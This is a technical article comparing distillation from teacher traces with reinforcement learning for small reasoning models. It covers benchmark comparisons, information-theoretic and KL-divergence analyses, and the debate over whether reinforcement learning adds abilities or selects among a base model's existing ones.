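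Mistral writes that its findings "contradict" DeepSeek's conclusion about small models. It cites similar scores on AIME 2024, better scores on MATH and GPQA, and slightly lower scores in programming. It also claims to contradict DeepSeek by showing that reinforcement learning improves a model that has already been distilled, but DeepSeek had expected that improvement.

The near tie shows that reinforcement learning can work well on a 24B model, but Mistral's conditions favored it more than DeepSeek's did. Mistral started from models that already had ordinary post-training, and in a related experiment its 24B starting checkpoint solved 32.2% of AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning. A model that strong produces many correct attempts to reward. Mistral also chose problems suited to a model of this size. It trained a 24B model with reinforcement learning solely to grade difficulty, had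 it attempt every mathematics problem 16 times, and removed the problems the model never solved or solved too easily. This left about 38,000 of the original 699,000 problems.

Mistral fine-tuned the student for four passes over the traces and picked the checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2024, which slightly inflates the distilled score on that test. The two versions also trained on different questions, because the distillation set added problems from public collections to those from the teacher's own training.

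The version trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning scored highest on six of the seven tests. It gained between 1.1 and 7.2 points over distillation alone and came within 2.9 points of the teacher on both years of AIME.

### The same questions for both methods

In the comparisons so far, the distilled and reinforcement-trained models learned from different questions. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used the same questions for both in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one copy of each of eight base models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and another copy on a teacher's traces. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, except for the smallest student, which learned from a 1.5B model trained the same way. The scores below are averages over three sets of mathematics problems.

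| Base model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.1 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 79.3 | 84.7 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 30.5 |
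| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 64.7 | 36.6 | not run |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation on every base model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It won by 28.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 1.0 to 4.5 points on the other six models where it won. Distillation sometimes scored higher on individual tests. For example, the distilled Qwen2.5-3B scored 66.2% on MATH-500, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 63.4%.

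Several features of the design put distillation at a disadvantage. The teacher was trained with the same recipe as the reinforcement learning students and had less than twice as many parameters as the largest of them, so it had far fewer abilities that they couldn't learn on their own than R1 did in DeepSeek's comparison. It generated one trace per question, and the distilled student trained on the set once. The team didn't filter out wrong answers in the main experiment. The comparison also matched questions but not training effort, since the reinforcement learning student generated and learned from many attempts at each question.

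The tests were easy by 2026 standards. One was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The other two draw on the MATH collection, so that kind of problem counts twice in the average. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens.

Javaheri and colleagues checked some of these choices. Keeping only correct traces, with eight tries per question, raised the distilled Qwen2.5-7B from 80.1 to 80.7, still below 82.2. Their figures for the 1.5B model are hard to interpret, because the student trained on filtered traces scored 42.9, far below the 61.1 in the main table, though they describe filtering as a slight improvement. For the 0.5B model, they tried up to eight traces per question and up to five passes over the data. Its GSM8K score stayed between 44.6% and 46.4%, against 48.5% with reinforcement learning, so more text from this teacher evidently wasn't what the student needed.

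Stronger teachers made the results worse. The Qwen2.5-7B student's score fell from 80.1 to 76.1 when the traces came from a 14B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and to 54.4 when they came from Qwen3-14B, a later reasoning model from Alibaba. The student may be too small to learn from a much better teacher, but the length limit could also explain the drop. With Qwen3-14B as its teacher, the student still scored 83.5% on GSM8K, where short answers suffice, but only 38.2% on MATH-500. Hu and colleagues' distilled model averaged 4,239 tokens per MATH-500 answer, about double this test's limit. The Oxford-led team found that a limit of 8,192 tokens made no difference in reinforcement learning, but those students weren't imitating a teacher that writes long answers.

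At 32 billion parameters, the ranking depends on the test. The team compared DAPO, the reinforcement learning model, with a released Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1, presumably DeepSeek's own, and found DAPO ahead by 93.6 to 91.4. In separate reports on AIME 2024, the order is reversed, with DAPO at about 50% and the distilled model at 72.6%. The team's tests are easier, and both models score near the maximum on them. The distilled model's 90.2% on MATH-500 is also 4.1 points below DeepSeek's own measurement, a larger gap than the 1.4 points separating the two models on that test. DAPO's MATH-500 score varies even more between reports, from 68.0% in Hu and colleagues' table to 91.6% in the team's comparison.

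The most consistent result is that distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best average on all five models that received both. The three Qwen models gained only 0.5 to 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, whereas Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.2 and Gemma 2B gained 6.8. Some of this gain may come from extra training, because these students trained on the traces in addition to the full reinforcement learning run. Another 2026 comparison, *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, also supports combining the methods. It builds the teacher's judgements into the reward signal for students of up to 4 billion parameters. Its Qwen3-4B averaged 58.96 on mathematics tests, 2.99 points more than with on-policy distillation.

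### Tasks beyond mathematics

Most of these scores come from mathematics, and programming contests are the only other area with an automatic checker. Distillation won on programming contests in both DeepSeek's and Mistral's experiments. Mistral also found that reinforcement learning in one area improved results in the other. Training on mathematics alone raised its 24B model from 22.7% to 38.3% on LiveCodeBench, close to the 42.7% it reached by training on code. Mistral didn't run the same test with distillation traces.

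The evidence on general tasks is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved performance on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at tasks that don't require reasoning. Hu and colleagues saw no such decline in their distilled model, which was trained only on AIME problems. It scored 75.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to psychology, compared with 70.9% for the best reinforcement learning model and 52.3% for the base model.

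Model size and test format may explain part of the disagreement. When Boizard and colleagues trained students only on mathematical questions, training on traces instead of short answers lowered scores on open-ended general questions by 23.6 points for the 0.5B student but only 1.6 for the 14B student. On general multiple-choice questions, traces improved the scores of the 7B and 14B students. Hu and colleagues tested the general knowledge of a 32B model with multiple-choice questions, so Boizard and colleagues' results would lead us to expect little harm.

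None of the direct comparisons covers coding agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps. LiveCodeBench is a poor substitute for an agent benchmark because each of its problems requires only one self-contained program.

### Which conditions predict the winner

| Comparison | Student | Teacher | Same questions | Same compute | Same test procedure | Distillation against reinforcement learning |
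|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-32B | Dev2, 671B | No | No | Yes | AIME 2024: 72.6 to 47.0 |
| *DAPO* against DeepSeek's distilled model | Qwen2.5-32B | Dev2, 671B | No | No | No | AIME 2024: 72.6 to 50 |
| *VAPO* against DeepSeek's distilled model | Qwen2.5-32B | Dev2, 671B | No | No | No | AIME 2024: 72.6 to 60.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | R1, 671B | No | No | Yes, apart from prompts | AIME 2024: 61.2 to 50.6 |
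| *Magistral* | Mistral Small 3, 24B | Magistral Medium | Partly | Not reported | Yes | Seven-test average: 54.2 to 53.8 |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Eight models, 0.5B to 8B | Qwen2.5-14B or 1.5B after reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Yes | Lost on seven models, won on one |
| Javaheri and colleagues, 32B check | Qwen2.5-32B | R1 | No | No | Yes | Three-test average: 91.4 to 93.6 |

The best predictor of which method wins is the teacher's strength relative to what the student can reach through reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the model that generated DeepSeek's distillation traces scored 27 points above the reinforcement learning student, and distillation won by 25.6 points. R1 scored 29 points above DAPO, and distillation on 920 of R1's answers beat DAPO by 10.6 points. Magistral Medium scored 8 points above the reinforcement learning student, and the methods tied. This also explains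 why a better reinforcement learning recipe weakens the case for distillation even when the teacher stays the same.

Task difficulty matters partly because it affects how far ahead the teacher can be. If a small model can reach 90% by learning from its own attempts, a teacher can be at most 10 points ahead. Distillation's large wins are all on competition problems and programming, and its losses are mostly on GSM8K, MATH and GPQA. GPQA is hard, yet it produced Mistral's clearest win for reinforcement learning. Mistral's teacher was only 2 points ahead on it, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't determine which method works better.

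The number of traces appears to matter less than which model wrote them. Training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples gave a score 11.4 points higher on AIME 2024 than training on Hu and colleagues' 920, but DeepSeek also filtered its traces and covered more subjects, and the two teams ran their own tests. With a weak teacher, eight times as many traces did not improve the 0.5B student.

The role of the base model's family is the least clear. The first four rows of the table all concern one Qwen model. Among the smaller students, the two most lopsided results were a 28-point loss by distillation for Llama-3.1-8B and a result in favor of distillation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But Javaheri and colleagues trained the Llama and Gemma models on easier questions and with a simpler prompt than the larger Qwen models, and gave them a teacher from a different family. Llama-3.2-3B was trained the same way as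 Llama-3.1-8B and lost only 4.5 points by distillation, so neither the model's family nor the use of a teacher from another family can explain the 8B model's loss.

Teacher strength is confounded with trace length. R1 writes thousands of tokens per problem, while the teacher in the comparison with matched questions came from the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe, whose 32B model averages 662 tokens on MATH-500. A student of R1 therefore learns both better mathematics and to write much longer solutions, and a limit of 2,048 tokens removes most of the benefit of the added length. Separating the two effects would require teachers of varying strength that write traces of similar length, the same questions for every student, and a token limit high enough for students to finish their answers. It would also require equal compute, which none of these comparisons established.

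## What each training signal tells the student

Distillation tends to win when the teacher is strong. But a trace contains far more information than a score even when the teacher is weak, so the amount of information can't explain why reinforcement learning did better on seven of the eight base models that Javaheri and colleagues trained on matched questions. The explanation depends on what the extra information is about and which errors each method penalises.

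### How many bits an example carries

Information theory measures how much an event tells an observer by how unlikely it seemed beforehand. An event with probability $q$ carries $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so a coin flip carries one bit and a certainty carries none. In distillation, every token of the teacher's trace is an event of this kind for the student. In reinforcement learning the student wrote the tokens itself, and only the score is news. If the student succeeds with probability $p$, the score carries on average

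$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, with a maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, uses this limit to estimate how much a whole training run can teach. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run provide at most 5.3 million bits. DeepSeek's distillation set has 4.3 billion tokens. If each token carried only 0.1 bits, as it would if the student already gave it a probability of 93%, the set would still contain about 430 million bits, about 80 times the most that R1-Zero's rewards could provide.

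Thinking Machines tested the estimate with LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. The smallest version adds 3 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, almost ten times the number of bits in the mathematics run. Reinforcement learning worked as well with this version as it did when training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, small LoRAs fell behind when the dataset was too large for them to store. Both results are consistent with the estimate, but neither experiment measured how many bits the models learned.

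The gap widens as attempts get longer, because a longer attempt still gets only one score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for long reasoning traces, and less than one per million for tasks that take many steps with tools. The essay also notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are much more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment seldom is.

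The same objection applies to a teacher's trace. Take a correct trace $y$ for a problem that the student solves with probability $p$. The student's probability for $y$ is $p$ times its probability for $y$ among all its correct solutions, so the information in the trace splits into two parts:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(y)} = \log_2\frac{1}{p} + \log_2\frac{1}{P(y \mid \text{correct})}.$$

The first part concerns getting the problem right, and the second concerns which correct solution the teacher happened to write. At 0.1 bits per token, a trace of 5,355 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's set, carries about 535 bits. With $p = 0.001$, only about 10 of those belong to the first part. Some of the other 525 may help on other problems, because they include the choice of method and habits such as checking a result. But they also include choices of wording, such as "so" or "therefore", and the loss doesn't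 separate these from the useful ones.

Reinforcement learning can separate useful steps from irrelevant details by comparing correct and incorrect attempts. If "therefore" appears equally often in both, GRPO raises its probability in some attempts and lowers it in others, and over many attempts the changes roughly cancel. A step that appears mainly in correct attempts keeps becoming more likely. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reasoned that fine-tuning, which makes no such comparison, must store many irrelevant details and should suffer more when a model can store little new information. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with only 13 adjustable parameters (26 bytes), its score on grade-school word problems rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%.

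The size of these gains is uncertain because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, but the gap between the methods doesn't depend on the starting score. The fine-tuned models learned from answers they hadn't written, and Morris and colleagues caution that training on a model's own outputs could give different results. The experiment also provides little evidence about which method works better in ordinary training, where fine-tuning can change billions of parameters, more than enough to learn the wording of the answers as well as the mathematics.

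*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, also argues against counting bits. It claims that fine-tuning a model repeatedly on its own correct attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning supplies a target at every token. It concludes that the reward's few bits matter more because they all concern success. The essay reports no experiment, and the two methods are more similar than it suggests. If the student keeps writing fresh attempts, fine-tuning on the correct ones changes its answers to a given question, on average, in the same direction as the simplest form of reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0. Any advantage of reinforcement learning must then come from details such as how often the student writes new attempts, how much weight each question gets, and how well the failed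 attempts cancel noise.

### Finding a first success

If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability $0.999^{16}$, or 98.4%. Only 1.6% of groups contain a success to reinforce, so the student needs 63 groups on average, or about 1,000 attempts, to produce one such group. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, that is 5 million tokens, nearly all of which provide no training signal. A teacher's trace provides a successful solution in about 5,000 tokens.

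Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, give the chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains both a success and a failure, and so is usable, as

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N,$$

which, like $H(p)$, is highest when the student succeeds half the time. The table applies both formulas to groups of 16. It also gives the part of a correct trace's information that concerns getting the problem right.

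| Student's success rate | Average bits in one score | Bits about correctness in a correct trace | Usable groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 | 14.9% |
| 5% | 0.286 | 4.3 | 56.0% |
| 25% | 0.811 | 2.0 | 99.0% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |

When the student solves a problem 50% of the time, a teacher's trace carries only as much information about correctness as a score does, but at a success rate of 0.1% it carries almost 900 times as much. Traces are therefore most valuable on problems that the student almost never solves. A teacher that can solve only problems the student already solves fairly often can provide little of this extra information.

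Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that demonstrations helped much more than reinforcement learning early in training. They built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model must diagnose why a training run failed. The base model scored 0.311 on the hard tasks. Fine-tuning on 1,200 reference demonstrations raised the score to 0.785, while 15 updates with GRPO raised it only to 0.314. The checker gives partial credit, so these scores aren't success rates. Fifteen updates are also very few, so the experiment doesn't show what longer reinforcement learning would have achieved.

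If a large model solves a problem 5% of the time and a small one 0.1% of the time, the large model gets 35 times as many usable groups from the same number of attempts. This difference could explain DeepSeek's failed runs on small models. Zhu and colleagues counted usable groups while training two models on software repair, with 64 groups of eight attempts in each batch. The 14B model averaged 25.9 usable groups per batch and the 32B model 30.9, so more than half of each model's groups were unusable. In their mathematics runs, a 4B model had slightly more usable groups than an 8B model, but the researchers had chosen the problems to suit the 4B model.

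A developer can thus make up for a student's small size by choosing easier problems, as Javaheri and colleagues did for their weakest base models. The student may still improve on harder problems, but only if what it learns on the easy ones carries over.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether more usable groups speed up learning. When only one or two of eight attempts succeeded, they restarted the model partway through a successful attempt, which made further successes more likely. When six or seven succeeded, they restarted it partway through a failed one. The 14B model's usable groups rose to 36.7 per batch, and it reached the ordinary run's best score after 170 updates instead of 300. The method can't help when all the attempts fail, because there is no successful attempt to restart from.

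### Two directions of divergence

The methods also differ in what they penalise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero only when the distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. Each term is multiplied by $P(y)$, so the divergence is most sensitive to outputs that are likely under $P$.

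Let $T(y)$ and $S(y)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a complete solution $y$. Distillation minimises the average of $-\log S(y)$ over solutions sampled from the teacher. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y T(y)\log T(y)$ gives

$$-\sum_y T(y)\log S(y) = \sum_y T(y)\log\frac{T(y)}{S(y)} - \sum_y T(y)\log T(y) = \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) + H(T),$$

where $H(T)$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its solutions are. Training the student doesn't change $H(T)$, so distillation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)$. If the teacher sometimes writes a solution to which the student gives almost no probability, $\log(T/S)$ becomes very large. The student must therefore cover everything the teacher does. When the developer keeps only correct traces, $T$ stands for the teacher's distribution over its correct solutions.

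For reinforcement learning, suppose the student maximises its average reward plus a bonus for variety, $\beta$ times its own entropy:

$$J(S) = \sum_y S(y)\,r(y) + \beta H(S).$$

Now define an ideal teacher $T^*(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With rewards of 1 and 0, it gives every correct solution the same high probability and every wrong one the same low probability. The divergence from the student to this teacher is

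$$\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T^*) = \sum_y S(y)\log S(y) - \sum_y S(y)\left[\frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z\right] = -\frac{J(S)}{\beta} + \log Z.$$

Since $\log Z$ doesn't depend on the student, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(S\|T^*)$. Javaheri and colleagues give a version of this proof, adapted from earlier work. The student's own probabilities now weight the terms, so the divergence penalises the student heavily for writing solutions the ideal teacher would rarely write, and much less for omitting some that the teacher would write.

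Take a problem with three possible solutions, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. At $\beta = 0.256$, the ideal teacher gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. Compare two imperfect students, one that spreads its answers and one that nearly always writes A:

| | A | B | C | Accuracy | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad student | 35% | 35% | 30% | 70% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
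| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The broad student scores better on the distillation measure, even though it is wrong 30% of the time, because the narrow student hardly ever writes B. The reinforcement learning measure penalises writing C more than leaving out B, so the narrow student scores better on it. Reinforcement learning could therefore give higher accuracy on a single attempt, even though each example provides less information.

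If a student could copy the ideal teacher exactly, both measures would be zero, so the difference between them matters only when the student is too small to do that or hasn't finished training. Real teachers also make mistakes, so reinforcement learning could do better than distillation simply because it has a better target. Those mistakes explain little of the 7B student's result in the matched comparison, because that student barely improved when it trained only on correct traces.

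The proof depends on the entropy bonus, which GRPO usually lacks. Zhu and colleagues set the bonus to zero and use no penalty for drifting from a reference model. The objective is then just average reward, so a student gets the maximum whether it always writes A, always writes B or alternates. Training can still narrow the student's answers because of how solutions are sampled. If the student already writes a correct solution often, that solution appears in more groups and gets more reinforcement. A correct solution that never appears gets none.

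DeepSeek's recipe, which does penalise drift from a reference model $R$, has a different ideal teacher. If $\beta$ now stands for the weight of the penalty, the target is proportional to $R(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. DeepSeek's weight of 0.001 practically rules out wrong solutions but keeps the correct ones in the reference model's proportions, so a correct solution that was rare compared with the other correct ones stays rare. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model during training, so the target kept changing.

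*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that when rewards are random, clipped updates mainly change the model's entropy. Clipping can therefore make a GRPO student's answers more or less varied, independently of the rewards and any entropy term.

Distillation also raises the probability of a rare correct answer faster than plain reward maximisation does, a difference that the two directions don't show. Suppose a correct answer has probability $p$ and the teacher always gives it. Distillation raises the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to $1-p$. Plain reward maximisation raises it in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 1,000 times smaller when $p$ is 0.001. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

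Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast*, found a related effect in on-policy distillation, where a developer can choose either direction of the KL divergence. They taught a student to use programming interfaces published after its release. $\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)$ transferred the teacher's knowledge, while $\mathrm{KL}(S\|T)$ worked poorly because its updates become very small for tokens the student considers unlikely. When the student was already fairly competent, $\mathrm{KL}(S\|T)$ did as well or better. This direction, which resembles reinforcement learning, is therefore better suited to making a student more reliable than to teaching it something new.

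### The model that invents its program's output

One test of this account is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model in the matched comparison that did better with distillation. It often answers a question by writing a Python program and then predicting its output without running it.

Javaheri and colleagues publish two examples. In one, the model computes the square root of 10 × 15 × 24 and correctly writes 60. In the other, it counts the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE" and writes 2,520, when the answer is 1,260. The error is in the code, which allows for the repeated E but not for the repeated L. The model invented the output, but 2,520 is what the visible code would print. Two examples can't show how often this habit causes errors, but the second shows that the program can be wrong as well as the output.

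In two separate training frameworks, reinforcement learning strengthened the model's habit of writing code. Most of its correct answers contained code, so the rewards favoured attempts with code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rarely got a correct answer with code, and reinforcement learning trained it to stop writing code. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern with other kinds of reasoning. The approaches with the highest success rates were more common, and weaker ones less common, in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning than in Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

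Distillation removed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of using code because the teacher's traces never used it. Training made the teacher's written reasoning more likely, and since probabilities must add up to one, this made code less likely even though the loss doesn't penalise it directly. This didn't depend on whether the student had succeeded with written reasoning before. Reinforcement learning could have made the same switch only if the student had tried reasoning in words, and succeeded, often enough for the rewards to favour it.

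Rewards for correct answers can't fully explain why the habit of using code grew, however. According to *Spurious Rewards*, the share of this family's answers that contained code rose from 65% to over 90% under rewards unrelated or even opposed to correctness. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The paper attributes this to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify whatever a model already does often. The content of the reward mattered more for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. *Mirage or Method* (2025) found that true rewards on logic puzzles reduced that model's use of code, while random rewards had no significant effect.

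The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B should also be read with some caution. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) found that random rewards improved its results on MATH-500 but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The paper argues that contamination, meaning test problems in a model's pretraining data, makes such results unreliable. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore be better recall of familiar problems. The change in how the model writes its answers is easier to trust, because it doesn't depend on whether the model had already seen the problems.

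The case supports the account of sampling better than the account of the two divergences. An ideal teacher would give a correct solution in words the same probability as a correct one in code, so $\mathrm{KL}(S\|T^*)$ permits the habit of writing code but doesn't favour it. The base model's starting point and the clip together favoured code. Javaheri and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning on the distilled copy, so their results don't show whether the habit returns once the student has another way to solve the problems.

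## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among those the base model has

Reinforcement learning strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of writing code, while training on a teacher's traces taught it another way to solve problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, for reasoning in general, reinforcement learning makes a model's correct solutions more frequent but adds none that the base model couldn't already write, whereas distillation can add them. If this selection thesis is right, pretraining limits how much a small model can gain from rewards, and only training on outside text can raise that limit.

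### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues tested the thesis with pass@k. A model that has learned to solve new problems should solve more problems than its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts, k, grows. The study compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with released versions trained by reinforcement learning. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger mathematics sets and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024. The base and trained versions used the same prompt and sampling settings.

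The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them at larger k on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The DAPO-trained model started nearly 30% ahead on AIME 2024 but fell behind as k increased.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tracked both measures during training. The held-out problems in the table come from the same collection as the training problems.

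| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

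Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points on those problems and by 5.2 points on the held-out ones. Most of the held-out decline came after step 150, when pass@1 on those problems had almost stopped rising. However, Reinforce++, one of five other algorithms tested, finished 0.5 to 0.6 points above the base model's pass@256 on all three sets. These differences are too small to show that it expanded the range of problems the model could solve, and they give no evidence that it narrowed that range.

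Lists of solved problems show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. On about 50 programming problems, a model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 after it, including one it had missed before.

The stronger claim, that the base model already contains every reasoning path of the trained one, depends on perplexity, the exponential of a text's average loss per token. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexity about as low as the most typical of the base model's own. But the test covered only two AIME problems with 16 solutions each, and an average can hide a rare step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token to which the base model assigns a probability of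 0.001 raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%.

Distillation produced a different curve, with DeepSeek's distilled 7B model staying well above its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The distilled model had learned from a far larger teacher and 800,000 samples, so the comparison with reinforcement learning was uneven. Javaheri and colleagues used the same questions for both methods and a much weaker teacher, and found the same contrast. Reinforcement learning usually gave the higher pass@1, but distillation raised pass@k more at high k, as expected from its loss.

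### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k checks only final answers, so a model given many attempts can get some problems right by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but flawed solutions can still end in the right number.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had an 8B model, distilled from a later version of R1, judge each solution several times, and they checked its judgments by hand on some of the hardest problems. When only the answer had to be correct, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version as the number of attempts per problem grew, as Yue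 and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept its lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

The stricter measure made less difference on other benchmarks. The base model solved most MATH-500 problems correctly within a few attempts, and reinforcement learning did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training data, which contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

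Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. For each model, they checked 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. Of the hardest problems left, the base model had sound solutions to five of the six with a clear verdict, and the trained model to four of six. The AIME samples are too small to rule out substantial lucky guessing.

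One solution that Wen and colleagues publish as correct also shows how hard it is to judge reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B had to find how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. It set up the right equation, but added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and calculated 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. Whether a reader would accept the solution depends on how strictly they treat arithmetic errors in a sound method. Wen and colleagues also require reasoning to be complete, so their measure penalises a base model that can solve a problem but leaves out steps.

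Programming tasks should settle the question, because a program that passes every test is almost never a guess, but published results differ. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on programming tasks. *AceReason-Nemotron*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that Wen and colleagues cite, reported a lasting advantage for reinforcement learning on a later edition of LiveCodeBench. Both results can be right, because the models and training data differed.

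Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning that no one checks. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for correct reasoning and}\quad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for flawed reasoning},$$

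where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training favours correct reasoning on average. If 10% of attempts reason correctly, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the averages are +1.87 and −0.21.

A flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer receives +2.13, the same as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues reran the DAPO recipe, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but many of those answers still came from flawed reasoning.

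The theorem is consistent with the selection thesis. It describes how training picks out good solutions that the model already writes, since the model has no correct reasoning to reinforce when $p_c$ is zero. The measurements are harder to reconcile with the thesis, because they suggest that pass@k overstates how many hard problems a base model can really solve.

### Solutions too rare to appear

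The limit of a base model's ability depends on how many attempts an experimenter allows. With a success rate of one in 1,000, a model has a 64% chance of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts. At one in 100,000, the chance is 1%. If reinforcement learning raised the lower rate to 10%, the improvement would count as a new ability under pass@1024, even though the base model could already have produced the solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, and they restrict their claim to practical numbers of attempts. Developers care whether training can make a model find solutions within that many attempts.

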